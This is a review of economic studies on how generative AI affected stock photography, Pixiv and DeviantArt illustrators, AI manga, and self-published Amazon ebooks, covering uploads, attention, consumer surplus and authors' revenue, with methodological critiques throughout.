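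Buyers want a picture that fits their article and that few others have used, partly because fresh images help a web page rank in search results. A new AI picture can meet both needs even if it closely resembles a thousand others. Critics who complain that stock pictures all look the same usually mean the lighting, poses and glossy finish. The embeddings come from a Google model trained to match images with search phrases, so they can distinguish a smiling businessman from a frowning one but probably capture a shared style less well. There is decent evidence that buyers found more pictures that suited them, but only weak evidence that the pictures became more diverse in lighting, poses and finish.

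### Photographers whose pictures became training data

Contributors may also withdraw because of how their uploaded pictures are used. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, study Unsplash, a site where about 360,000 photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI. The researchers compare photographers whose work was in the dataset with others on the site.

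Photographers with pictures in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer images a month. Professionals and prolific contributors reacted more strongly than amateurs. People with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when image generators became widely known, which suggests that photographers were reacting to competition from AI, not only to a change in the rules.

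Unsplash chose nature photographs that its editors had already selected rather than a random sample, and nature photographers might have uploaded less in 2020 because the pandemic restricted travel. The best evidence against this explanation is that Instagram posting did not fall in the same way among a subsample of photographers whose accounts the researchers could follow there. So these people were still taking and sharing photographs, just not on Unsplash.

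Affected photographers also uploaded images that were about 30% less novel than the existing stock, and variety fell by about 5%. The researchers measured both from text descriptions of the pictures. Much of the change came from which photographers left, since individual photographers' uploads did not become less novel. Peukert and colleagues extrapolate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the supply of new images, assuming that everyone would react as these nature photographers did. Because Unsplash pictures are free, the study measures people's willingness to share work rather than lost sales. That willingness also matters to AI companies, which need new pictures to train on.

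### What agencies have reported since

The marketplace data end in 2024, and the agencies' recent results are much worse. Shutterstock's revenue fell 33% from a year earlier to $173.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), which summarises the company's filing. Content revenue and paid downloads both fell 19%, with downloads dropping from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. Subscribers fell from 1.06 million to 890,000. Because content revenue and downloads fell at the same rate, the drop in content revenue seems to come from fewer customers, not lower prices.

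Getty Images filed for bankruptcy protection on October 21, 2026, but the filing is limited evidence of AI's effect on the company. Rijo (2026), in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, puts its debt at about $1.46 billion. The company has asked the court for permission to keep paying photographers as normal, and a hearing on its plan is due on December 14. Its revenue fell only 2.5% in the second quarter, to $229.1 million. StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) quotes the chief executive describing pressure on the agency business and on iStock, its cheaper online shop, while sales to large companies grew.

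Getty's management named three causes of the weak quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026). An abandoned merger with Shutterstock had cost more than $100 million. Agency work was in a long decline as clients made more pictures themselves, and AI had sped this up. Generative AI had also cut the traffic that search engines send to iStock, so fewer new customers arrived. The marketplace study cannot measure this last kind of displacement. A photographer can lose a sale because the buyer never reaches the site, even if the buyer would have preferred her picture to an AI one.

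*The Silent Collapse* (2025), which the picture agencies' trade body CEPIC republished from an industry consultant, puts the potential loss from AI at $232 million to $698 million a year. These figures are an assumed 5% and 15% of an estimated $4.65 billion market. The size of the market is also uncertain, since Goldberg and Lam cite an estimate of $6.4 billion for 2022.

The same article predicted that agencies would recover some income by licensing their archives to AI companies. It put Shutterstock's revenue from this at $104 million a year, rising to $250 million by 2027. The part of Shutterstock's business that includes data licensing brought in only $15.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 76%, or about $63 million at an annual rate. Shutterstock's content revenue was about $37 million lower than in the same quarter of 2025, or nearly $150 million at an annual rate. Revenue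 totals cannot show whether AI caused most of that drop, but if it did, Shutterstock alone has already lost more than half of the low-end estimate for the whole world.

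## Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

On Pixiv, the largest website for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics, anyone can view the pictures for free. Unlike stock photographers, artists there can't rely on licence fees, so they have to turn viewers into customers. Some sell monthly subscriptions to extra work through Pixiv's linked service Fanbox or through Patreon. Others take paid requests for drawings or sell printed books. Bookmarks matter to artists because a viewer who saves one picture may later pay for more.

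Kim and colleagues studied what happened when a good anime image generator reached this market. They measured how many works were made and how much attention they received, not artists' income. Pixiv earns money from adverts, premium memberships and a 10% cut of subscriptions and requests, so many more AI images could raise its revenue even if human artists lost viewers.

### Why comics make a comparison group

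On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription writing tool, at prices from $10 a month. In November 2022, AI posts made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. By July 2025, Pixiv had about 360,000 posts tagged with NovelAI's name, compared with fewer than 12,000 each for DALL-E and Midjourney.

The gap arose because the generator produced a different picture each time, even from the same prompt. Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same anime character playing guitar in a business suit, and got guitars with different fittings and shirts with different buttons. Either picture would work as an illustration, but comic readers would notice the shirt changing from one panel to the next.

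Kim and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, with illustrators as the exposed group and comic artists as the less exposed one. The sample contains 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before NovelAI's launch, with data from April 2021 to March 2023. Uploads by the two groups moved together in the eight months before the launch. Kim and colleagues sorted artists by what they had mostly posted before the launch and counted all their later posts, so illustrators who switched to comics stayed in the illustrator group.

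Pixiv requires creators to label AI posts, runs its own detection algorithm and takes reports from users. Fewer than 0.5% of incumbent creators went on to use AI for most of their posts. Almost all the AI pictures came from newcomers, who uploaded about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for incumbent illustrators. The labels would miss an artist who had AI suggest a rough sketch and then drew the picture by hand, so actual AI use was probably higher.

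### How much uploads fell

After the launch, incumbent illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, with a margin of error from about 5% to 15%. The fall was 11.3% excluding the few AI posts.

This change was in total output more than in what a typical artist did. Half of the illustrators had averaged one post a month or less, while the most productive 1% had averaged more than 12, so the same percentage cut lowers the total more when a prolific artist makes it. The top 1% cut their uploads by about 15% and the other groups in the more productive half by 7% to 10%, but the less productive half uploaded 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

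The 10.1% estimate probably understates the loss because it leaves out people who quit. The data include each artist only from their first post to their last, so a temporary break counts as months with no posts, but the months after an artist quits aren't counted. The comparison with comic artists also lowers the estimate, because they faced some AI competition too. If the harm is proportional to the AI share of posts, adjusting for this puts the effect on illustrators at about 12%.

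Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, counted Pixiv's active accounts and found that established creators were as active as before. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show whether illustrators would otherwise have posted more, as some comic artists did. It did find that the number of newcomers making art without AI fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in the first months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023.

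### Artists who sell their work

Kim and colleagues call creators commercial if more than half of their posts before the launch linked to a page that sells subscriptions, books or other paid work. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists, and uploads by other illustrators fell 9.4% relative to other comic artists. These figures have different baselines, so they don't show that the illustrators with the most to lose cut back the most. The paper's coefficients give a different picture when all four groups share one baseline.

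| Change in uploads relative to non-commercial comic artists | Non-commercial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Comic artists | 0% | +12% |
| Illustrators | −9% | −4% |

Commercial illustrators held up better than other illustrators. The 14.3% gap between commercial illustrators and commercial comic artists opened because the comic artists increased their output, which might have nothing to do with AI. Kim and colleagues note that comic artists may upload more to advertise their books around Comic Market, a huge sales event for self-published work, which in August 2022 held its first summer edition since the pandemic break. If sales events were recovering, comic artists with books to promote would have benefited most. The 14.3% is the effect of AI only if commercial illustrators would have increased their output by as much without AI.

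Uploads are also a poor guide to income, particularly because the businesses that handle the money set their own rules. Skeb, a commission site, accepts only work that creators draw themselves, according to Automaton's *Japanese porn site sees large influx of AI-generated art* (2022). AI users could compete for subscriptions during the study period, and Wei and Tyson found that 16.4% of AI posts linked to Fanbox, compared with 5% of human ones. *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content* (Pineda, 2023) reports that Fanbox and three other Japanese sites banned or restricted AI content within two days in May 2023. Pixiv tightened its own rules the same month, which is why Kim and colleagues stopped their analysis in March. Their analysis covers six months when AI pictures were new, Pixiv's rules were loose and Fanbox was still open to AI users. Since then, the bans may have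 reduced artists' losses, or better generators may have increased them.

### Lost attention

New bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics, three times the fall in uploads. An artist can lose subscribers this way even if nobody chooses between her picture and an AI one, because viewers see more pictures, save roughly as many as before, and are less likely to come across hers. Wei and Tyson's figures fit this account. Weekly uploads to Pixiv rose by more than 50% between October 2022 and May 2023, with no matching rise in views or comments, and by April 2023 AI pictures were receiving 32% of the bookmarks on new posts.

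The 30% estimate comes from illustrations that were already online at the launch, because Kim and colleagues compare each post with itself before and after that date. Posts on Pixiv collect about 46% of their bookmarks in their first month, and the study mostly captures the slower accumulation after that, so new illustrations could have lost more or less. Some viewers may also have turned to comics to avoid AI pictures, which would widen the gap between illustrations and comics without illustrators losing the full 30%.

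Most art on Pixiv is fan art of existing games, comics and shows, and the best evidence that AI competition caused the loss comes from differences between these franchises. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. A franchise with 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 500 AI illustrations a month after it scores 0.5. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest score, while the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* scored close to zero.

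By the paper's estimates, illustrators in a franchise that scores 0.5 cut uploads by about 7% more than illustrators in one that scores zero, and their posts lost about 45% more bookmarks. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both drops are measured relative to comic artists who draw the same franchise, so a game going out of fashion would not by itself produce this pattern.

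### Avoiding AI's subjects

Illustrators attach tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform" to help viewers find their work. Kim and colleagues ranked illustrators by how common their usual tags were among AI posts. Before the launch, about a fifth of the tags used by the most exposed 15% were among those with the greatest influx of AI posts. After the launch, that share fell by about 2 percentage points, while other illustrators used such tags slightly more. In a separate ranking by franchise, the most exposed illustrators also spread their work across more franchises, by 0.06 a month relative to the rest, or about one extra franchise per artist every 17 months.

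Kim and colleagues interpret these changes as avoiding competition and hedging against it. Regression to the mean, a simpler explanation, could produce part of the same pattern. An illustrator with varied tastes might have happened to spend 2022 drawing only *Genshin Impact*. She would rank among the most exposed, and when she returned to her usual mix she would seem to be avoiding AI. Artists who happened to draw few of the subjects most common in AI images that year would move the other way, as the less exposed illustrators did. Repeating the ranking with a made-up launch date a year earlier would show how much of the change happens anyway.

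Even if the response is real, it may not make Pixiv more varied. If a *Pokémon* artist starts drawing *Naruto* and a *Naruto* artist starts drawing *Pokémon*, each has a broader portfolio but the site's mix stays the same. Avoiding AI's tags makes human work less like AI work, but it could also push artists into the same few remaining subjects.

Wei and Tyson used a Gini index to measure how concentrated the themes of the whole collection were. The index is 0 when every tag has the same number of works and approaches 1 when a few tags have nearly all of them. It rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023, then fell to 0.88 by December. The increase came from pictures of female characters, which grew from 41% to 53% of posts, and adult content, which grew from about 20% to more than 30%. Without works tagged for female characters, the index stayed at about 0.79. The index counts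 AI and human posts together, so the increase doesn't show that human artists narrowed their range. Tags also can't show whether two pictures of the same character look alike.

### DeviantArt and the effect on popular artists

Pixiv's artists faced competition from an outside tool, whereas DeviantArt, one of the largest general art sites, launched its own generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. DeviantArt also made the art on its site available as training data by default, but reversed this two days later after an outcry. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists on DeviantArt with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. DeviantArt's editors had featured everyone in both groups before 2021, and none of them posted AI work. After the launch, digital artists published 21% fewer works relative to the craft makers. A simpler regression gives a fall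 of 12%, which is not statistically significant.

Lin does not attribute the fall in posting on DeviantArt to a loss of attention. Views and downloads per work did not fall significantly, and favourites and comments fell in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among 1,467 artists who also had professional Instagram accounts, digital artists posted about 24% less on DeviantArt, but their Instagram posting did not change significantly. Like the Unsplash photographers, they seem to have kept making pictures and withheld them from a site they no longer trusted. Kim and colleagues could not track posting on other sites, so some of the work missing from Pixiv may also have appeared elsewhere. That would be a loss for Pixiv's viewers but not a fall in the number of human-made works.

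A site's stance on AI can itself affect how much artists upload. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art sites. Creators uploaded less after Lofter launched an image generator and slightly more after Graffiti Kingdom banned AI art. Lofter took its generator offline within two days, according to the study's appendix, *Platform AI Policies*, but uploads were still lower six months later. Pixiv formally allowed AI images in late October 2022, with labels, a filter and separate rankings. Some illustrators may have been reacting to that decision, and the Pixiv study cannot separate its effect from that of NovelAI's launch in the same month.

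Kim and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the average effect by looking only at successful artists. Their reasoning is sound, since a sample of only the most productive 1% on Pixiv would have shown a fall of 15% instead of 10% and missed the increase among the less productive half. But this explains little of the gap between Pixiv and DeviantArt, because even the top 1% on Pixiv cut back less than Lin's artists did. Lin's estimate is also imprecise, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 34%, so the true effects on the two sites could be the same.

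Kim and colleagues also ranked artists by how much they posted, which does not necessarily reflect their popularity. Evidence on whether popular artists cut back more is mixed. Lofter's more popular creators did, but Lin found similar falls among artists whose earlier work had received many, some or few downloads. Wei and Tyson's data suggest that AI competed most strongly with the middle of the market. In a sample week in May 2023, the typical AI picture got more views and bookmarks than the typical human one, but human pictures at the 99th percentile got three times as many views as AI pictures at the same percentile.

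### Comics since 2023

Comics have since lost much of the protection that AI's technical limits gave them. *My Dear Wife, Will You Be My Lover?*, a four-volume AI manga released on December 28, 2025, topped the young adult chart at Comic C'moA, Japan's largest ebook shop according to Automaton's *AI-generated manga becomes top-ranked in Japan’s biggest e-book store* (2026). It was ninth overall on January 6, according to Kotaku's *One of the Best-Selling Manga in Japan Right Now* (2026). Some reviewers complained of "cut-and-pasted characters", almost the reverse of the problem in 2022, when a character's clothes would not stay the same. A commenter on Automaton's article noted that the shop let people read the first chapter without registering, so curiosity may have inflated the ranking.

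Another AI manga led the February 2026 popularity vote on Jump Rookie, a site where the publisher Shueisha looks for new talent, with more than 15,700 views. Amber V (2026) reports in *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga* that Shueisha disqualified it because the company's digital magazine does not publish AI manga. A human-made entry with 11,700 views then took the lead. Đorđe P reports in *Japanese adult manga platform tightens restrictions on AI-generated content to prevent oversaturation* that Fanza Doujin, a shop for adult comics and illustrations, limited each seller to three AI works a month after submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. IPI Comics, a smaller publisher, complains in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) that a growing number of AI submissions is wasting its editors' time, though it gives no count.

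These cases are individual successes and complaints, so they do not show what share of comics AI now makes. They do show that AI comics can win readers and that human comic artists increasingly depend on publishers and shops to keep AI work out. They also mean that nobody could simply repeat the Pixiv study today, because comparing illustrators with comic artists would show no effect if AI were hurting both groups equally.

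## What the surge of new ebooks is worth to readers

Japanese comic shops and publishers have tried to limit or exclude AI work. Amazon's Kindle store accepts AI books if authors disclose them to the company, and it caps how many titles an author can upload in a day. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new English-language ebooks held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, and exceeded 300,000 a month by late 2025. Their main result is the change in consumer surplus, which measures the benefit to readers, not authors' income. They first estimated that the extra books could raise consumer surplus by between a quarter and a half, but have since cut that estimate to less than 10%.

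### Counting ten million books

Because Amazon publishes no list of its new ebooks, Reimers and Waldfogel used its advanced search to count the releases in 30 categories for each month from 2020 to 2025. They drew about 160 random titles per category and month, roughly 333,000 in all, and gave titles from crowded categories more weight so that the sample represents all ten million releases. A separate dataset of about 479,000 titles lets them follow authors' careers. It contains every book released since 2008 in eight narrow subcategories, such as US travel and mysteries with women sleuths.

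Growth varied widely by subject. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but only 1.3 times as many literature and fiction books. The surge hardly shows outside Amazon. New ISBNs, the identifying codes traditional publishers obtain for their books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

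To find out how much of the growth came from AI, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 sampled books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged almost nothing from before 2023, which suggests few false positives. Multiplying their yearly totals by the share of books not flagged gives the number without detected AI text.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
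|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025. The number of human books did not fall, so this count shows no crowding out of the kind seen on Pixiv and the stock image site. But the detector was run only on each book's opening, so a book whose author wrote the first chapter and generated the rest would count as human-written.

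### From ratings to usage

Reimers and Waldfogel use rating counts as a stand-in for sales and adjust them for each book's age. They counted each book's ratings on February 6 and April 5, 2026, and calculated how fast ratings grow at each age. If month-old books typically go from 10 ratings to 12 over those 58 days, the daily growth rate is ln(12/10) ÷ 58, or about 0.3%. They compound the rates for all later ages to project a book's total ratings at 72 months.

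The projection treats books without ratings separately. If a tenth of the unrated books of a certain age gained ratings between the two dates, and those books averaged two each, it counts every unrated book of that age as having 0.2 ratings. It also assumes that new books will gain ratings over time as older ones have. Almost all the older books are by people, so if readers lose interest in AI books sooner, the method overestimates how many ratings those books will get.

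The evidence linking ratings to sales comes from estimates by the data firm Bookstat for 2017 to 2022. The correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales is nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, so by then ratings account for only about a third of the variation in log sales. That is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of books, but ratings are a poor guide to a single title's sales. The data also end before AI books arrived.

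The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a related objection in *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the January 2026 version. Fradkin, who works for Amazon but was speaking for himself, says platforms keep changing how they ask for ratings, so the number of ratings per sale changes even when sales do not.

### Why the average can fall while the 200th-best book improves

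Suppose a category gets 1,000 new books a month, all written by people. Of these, 200 eventually get at least 50 ratings, and ten get more than 1,000. AI then adds 2,000 books a month, of which 100 reach 50 ratings and none reaches 1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New books | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Books with at least 50 ratings | 200 | 300 |
| Share with at least 50 ratings | 20% | 10% |
| Books with more than 1,000 ratings | 10 | 10 |

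A book picked at random is now half as likely to reach 50 ratings as it was before AI. But the number of books that reach 50 ratings has risen from 200 to 300, so the 200th-best book now has more ratings than the 200th-best did before. The top ten books are the same as before.

The improvement depends on AI books varying in quality. If all 2,000 had received exactly 30 ratings, the 200th-best book would have been no better, however many more AI books arrived. Benzell and Fradkin suspect that AI makes good-enough books easier to write but rarely produces an outstanding one, which would explain why the middle of the list improved and the top did not.

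Amazon roughly follows this pattern. After 2022, average usage per new book fell, and it fell more in the categories where releases grew fastest. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the top 100 books per category and month, but found improvement at lower ranks. In the May revision, the cutoff is 200. Beyond about rank 600, a 10% increase in a category's releases is associated with about 12% more ratings at the same rank.

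Most reading is of top-ranked books. On average, according to the January paper, the top 100 books per category and month make up 2% of releases and receive 43% of all ratings, and the next 100 receive another 15%. Lower-ranked books still sell some copies. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that a book ranked 100th sells an average of 2,291 copies in its first five years, and one ranked 1,000th sells 397. These figures include some loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. The typical book at rank 1,000 sells only 57 copies.

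Fradkin doubts that the rise at given ranks shows better books. If romance becomes more popular, for example, readers leave more ratings and authors write more romances, so releases and ratings rise together even if AI hasn't improved anything. He also pointed out that nobody had checked whether AI had written any of the better-ranked books. The May revision partly addresses this objection by running the detector on a random sample.

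### Who uses AI, and how their books do

AI books get about 61% fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month. Their average rating is about 0.2 stars lower, and their sales ranks are worse. AI books cost $7.94 on average, compared with $16.46 for human books, so higher prices don't explain their lower usage.

Much of the ratings gap between AI books and other books comes from who uses AI. Across all authors in the eight subcategories, AI books from 2025 had 78% fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, the gap was 29%. More than 40% of books by authors who debuted after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before. Among those earlier authors, the more successful ones use AI less.

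They credit better technology for a narrowing of that same-author gap from 35% in 2023, but the evidence for this is weak. The margins of error are much wider than the change, and once they account for how many AI books an author has already published, the gap is 35% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The overall gap narrowed much more clearly, mostly because stronger authors started using AI.

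Some newcomers publish at a rate no unaided writer could match. One author has 456 titles in the eight subcategories, which have 37 ratings in total. The tenth most prolific author of each year released about 20 books until 2022, and more than 100 in 2025.

Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether existing authors were giving up by grouping them by the month of their first book and tracking each group's total output, allowing for the usual change in productivity over a career. Output by authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 held steady until mid-2023, then rose above its earlier level from 2024. The abstract of the paper's newest version adds that these authors' non-AI output remained stable, so the extra releases contain AI text.

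This differs from Pixiv, where almost no incumbent illustrators adopted AI and their uploads fell. But a group's total output can hold steady while many members quit, if a few others publish far more. Output also doesn't measure pay, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell in most fiction genres they studied, even for books without AI text.

### The surplus formula

Reimers and Waldfogel turn usage into consumer surplus with a logit model, a standard way to describe people choosing one option from many. In its plain form, surplus is proportional to

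log(1 + sum of exp(quality)),

where the sum runs over all the books on offer. "Quality" here means whatever makes people buy a book, including a low price. The exponential of a book's quality equals the number of people who buy it for each person who buys nothing, and the 1 in the formula stands for buying nothing.

Suppose 100 people can each choose one of two novels, and 20 buy the first, 10 buy the second and 70 buy neither. The exponentials are 20/70 = 0.286 and 10/70 = 0.143, so surplus is log(1 + 0.286 + 0.143) = 0.357. Adding an AI novel with an exponential of 0.05 raises surplus to log(1.479) = 0.391, a gain of about 10%. The AI novel sells 3.4 copies on average, about 1.0 to people who would have bought one of the other two novels and 2.4 to people who would have bought nothing.

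That split follows from the formula, which assumes that a new book draws buyers from every alternative in proportion to its popularity. Novels probably compete with other novels more than with not reading. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore use a nested logit, whose parameter sigma measures how closely books substitute for one another. At 0 the model is the plain logit. Near 1, a new book takes almost all its buyers from other books, so it adds little. They set sigma at 0.443, a value from their earlier research, and estimate that AI books raised the surplus from 2025's releases by 7.2%. The gain is 9.8% with a sigma of 0.25 and 3.2% with a sigma of 0.75.

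The model assumes a market of ten possible purchases a year for every American, so actual usage is a small fraction of the market. The ratio of surplus with AI books to surplus without them is therefore approximately (1/h) raised to the power of 1 − sigma, where h is the share of usage that goes to human books. All three estimates for 2025 fit an h of about 0.88, which means AI books drew about 12% of usage while making up 53% of releases. The same calculation puts their share of usage at about 6% in 2024 and under 1% in 2023.

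The surplus estimate depends on counts of ratings, which may understate the usage of AI books. The January paper's formula for converting ratings into sales implies that a book with 5 ratings has sold about 92 copies, or 18 per rating, while one with 1,000 ratings has sold about 3,150, or 3 per rating. The surplus calculation treats every rating as the same amount of usage, so it gives too little weight to books with few ratings. Part of the difference in sales per rating may be statistical noise, but if it is real, AI's share of sales was higher than 12%.

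### How the estimate shrank

| Version | What it compares | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 paper | Books as made in 2023–25 with books as made in 2020–22 | +21% with actual releases, +24% if releases doubled, +53% if they tripled |
| NBER digest, May 2026 | The same | About +5% with actual releases, +10% if they tripled |
| May 2026 revision | Each year's releases with and without AI books | +0.4% in 2023, +3.3% in 2024, +7.2% in 2025 |
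| Latest abstract | With and without AI books | "only modestly" |

The January version compares two hypothetical worlds, one where every book comes from the process that produced the releases of 2020 to 2022 and one where every book comes from the process of 2023 to 2025. If both have the same number of books, surplus is 13% lower in the second because its average book is worse. The actual increase, from 3.6 million releases to 6.7 million, more than makes up for that loss. The headline range of "a quarter to a half" comes from the scenarios in which releases double or triple and stay at that level.

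*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a digest by NBER, the economics research bureau that issued the paper, describes the same comparison, the same numbers of books and the same 13% loss from lower quality, but much smaller gains. Moving from equal numbers of books to the actual numbers raised surplus by 39% in the January paper and by 21% in the digest. Since the loss from lower quality is unchanged, the revision must concern how much the extra books are worth. Treating books as closer substitutes would shrink the gain in this way, but the digest does not mention such a change or give any other reason.

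The May revision removes the books with AI text from one year's releases and calculates how much surplus disappears. This is a better test of AI's effect than the January method, which counts every difference between the two periods as an effect of AI, including changes in human authors' output and in public demand for ebooks. January's 53% applies to a distant future in which the whole stock of books comes from a tripled flow of new ones, whereas May's 7% covers only one year's new releases. Because readers can also choose older books, the gain across all their reading is smaller than 7%.

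Removing the AI books from the calculation also assumes that nothing would have replaced them. This makes the estimated gain too high if, for example, a novelist who used AI would otherwise have written the book by hand. Undetected AI books make the estimate too low. A single-digit percentage gain seems a fair reading for 2025, which is small for a market whose supply had tripled. But the gain was growing quickly, from under 1% two years earlier, and the data don't cover the models of 2026.

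### What usage misses

In the logit formula, every extra book raises surplus, however bad it is, because readers can sort through books without effort. In Goldberg and Lam's model of stock images, sorting does take effort, and enough bad pictures can reduce sales. The economics blog Conversable Economist, which judges the ebook study favourably, calls more choice a modest gain on the important condition that readers can easily ignore the bad books.

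Readers on Amazon mostly seem able to find human-written books. Average usage of these books stayed roughly constant through 2025, when clutter was at its worst, and it should have fallen if readers were struggling to find them. But the average could have stayed constant even if unknown authors, whom readers find by browsing, were read less, and usage figures do not measure the time readers spend searching.

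Librarians also spend time trying to keep AI books out of their catalogues. A Governing article quoted by FlowingData (2025) describes how they look up the author of a suspicious title and may find 30 others, all from the last two years and none with a review. If a library does this for every doubtful ebook, it spends time that Amazon's ratings don't reflect.

The formula also treats every purchase as a benefit, even if the buyer was misled. Limbong (2024) reports that Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, found books on the subject for sale under her name that she had not written. She called them useless even to a beginner and worried that potential customers for her newsletters and classes would see them and go elsewhere. In the study, a disappointed buyer's one-star rating counts as one more unit of usage. The lower star ratings of AI books reflect some of this disappointment, but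 the surplus calculation does not include them.

Such mistakes are likely because, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes, buyers find it hard to judge a book before they pay. The consequences are probably worst in non-fiction, where AI books are most common. A travel guide with invented train times can ruin a holiday, which is a greater loss than an evening spent on a dull novel.

Waldfogel's own research shows that purchases can be a poor measure of how much buyers benefit, even without AI. In *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products*, Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025) compared the video games people bought with how long they played them. They estimate that fully informed buyers would spend half as much, and that their surplus would rise by more than their current total spending. Games differ from books, but buyers who misjudge games that badly probably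 misjudge some AI ebooks too, in which case readers gain less from the surge than the ratings suggest.

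## Whether AI-written fiction takes sales from human authors

Readers can gain from a larger catalogue while the authors in it earn less. Chakrabarty and colleagues used daily sales figures for self-published ebooks, which measure dilution more directly than ratings do. They found that novels with a lot of AI text earn about half as much as human-written ones, and that launch revenue for human-written books fell in most genres between 2023 and 2025. Dilution would produce such a fall, but the study cannot show that AI caused it.

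### What AI novels earn

Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample of genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and followed their sales to June 2026. They first removed books that had never ranked better than 1.5 million in Amazon sales, since these hardly sell. Because AI books sell worse than others, this step probably makes their share of the sample lower than their share of all books on Amazon. The sample has 14,419 books in eight genres, from sports romance to science fiction. Buyers were not told whether any of them contained AI text. The researchers collected the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through the AI-text detector Pangram.

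| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Novels in the last group earned, on average, about 49% as much as those with no AI text, based on dividing each group's revenue share by its book share. Their copies were only about 8% cheaper, so most of the gap comes from selling fewer copies. The result depends somewhat on the cutoff for the last group, which takes 15.2% of revenue with a cutoff of 10% AI text and 7.1% with a cutoff of 50%.

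The table averages each book's launch figures over three years of releases, so it doesn't show how quickly AI books' share of sales grew. In early 2023 they had almost no sales. By the second quarter of 2026, books with more than 25% AI text made up about 20% of the sample's sales, books with some AI text but no more than 25% made up about 19%, and books with none made up about 60%.

A few AI novels were hits. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and one author name brought in $1.7 million from eight books. Other authors relied on volume. A romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. The study would count her as 21 authors, so it understates how concentrated AI publishing is.

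Of 824 authors who released a book with substantial AI text, only 311 (38%) published more per month afterwards. The paper emphasises the higher share among those who went on to release more such books, 287 of 385 (75%), but that group leaves out everyone who tried AI once and stopped.

### Why the catalogue figures exaggerate dilution

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books in the sample grew 38.3-fold, the number selling at least one copy a quarter grew 19.2-fold, and total revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by about 54%.

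Much of this growth comes from the sample's start date. The sample has no books released before January 2023, so the catalogue starts almost empty and can only grow. A constant number of releases per quarter would have produced a 13-fold rise over 13 quarters. The remaining growth means later quarters averaged about three times as many releases as the first. Even that may overstate the growth, since the first quarter contains only about 376 books and Reimers and Waldfogel found much slower growth in Amazon's literature and fiction category.

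The start date also distorts revenue per book, because most novels sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the 13th quarter there are 1,300 books, which earn $34,000 in total, or about $26 each. That is 74% less than the $100 average in the first quarter, although AI played no part and demand did not change.

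The 8.9-fold rise in revenue doesn't measure market growth. If a reader buys a 2024 thriller instead of one from 2019, the study records the new sale but not the lost one. It therefore can't show how much of AI novels' revenue is new spending, or how much income established authors who live off older books lost to them.

### Comparing books at the same age

The study's best evidence is a comparison of early revenue for books released in 2023 and 2025. For each book, Chakrabarty and colleagues added up revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. The 2023 books' extra two years on sale therefore don't affect the comparison, and neither does the size of the catalogue.

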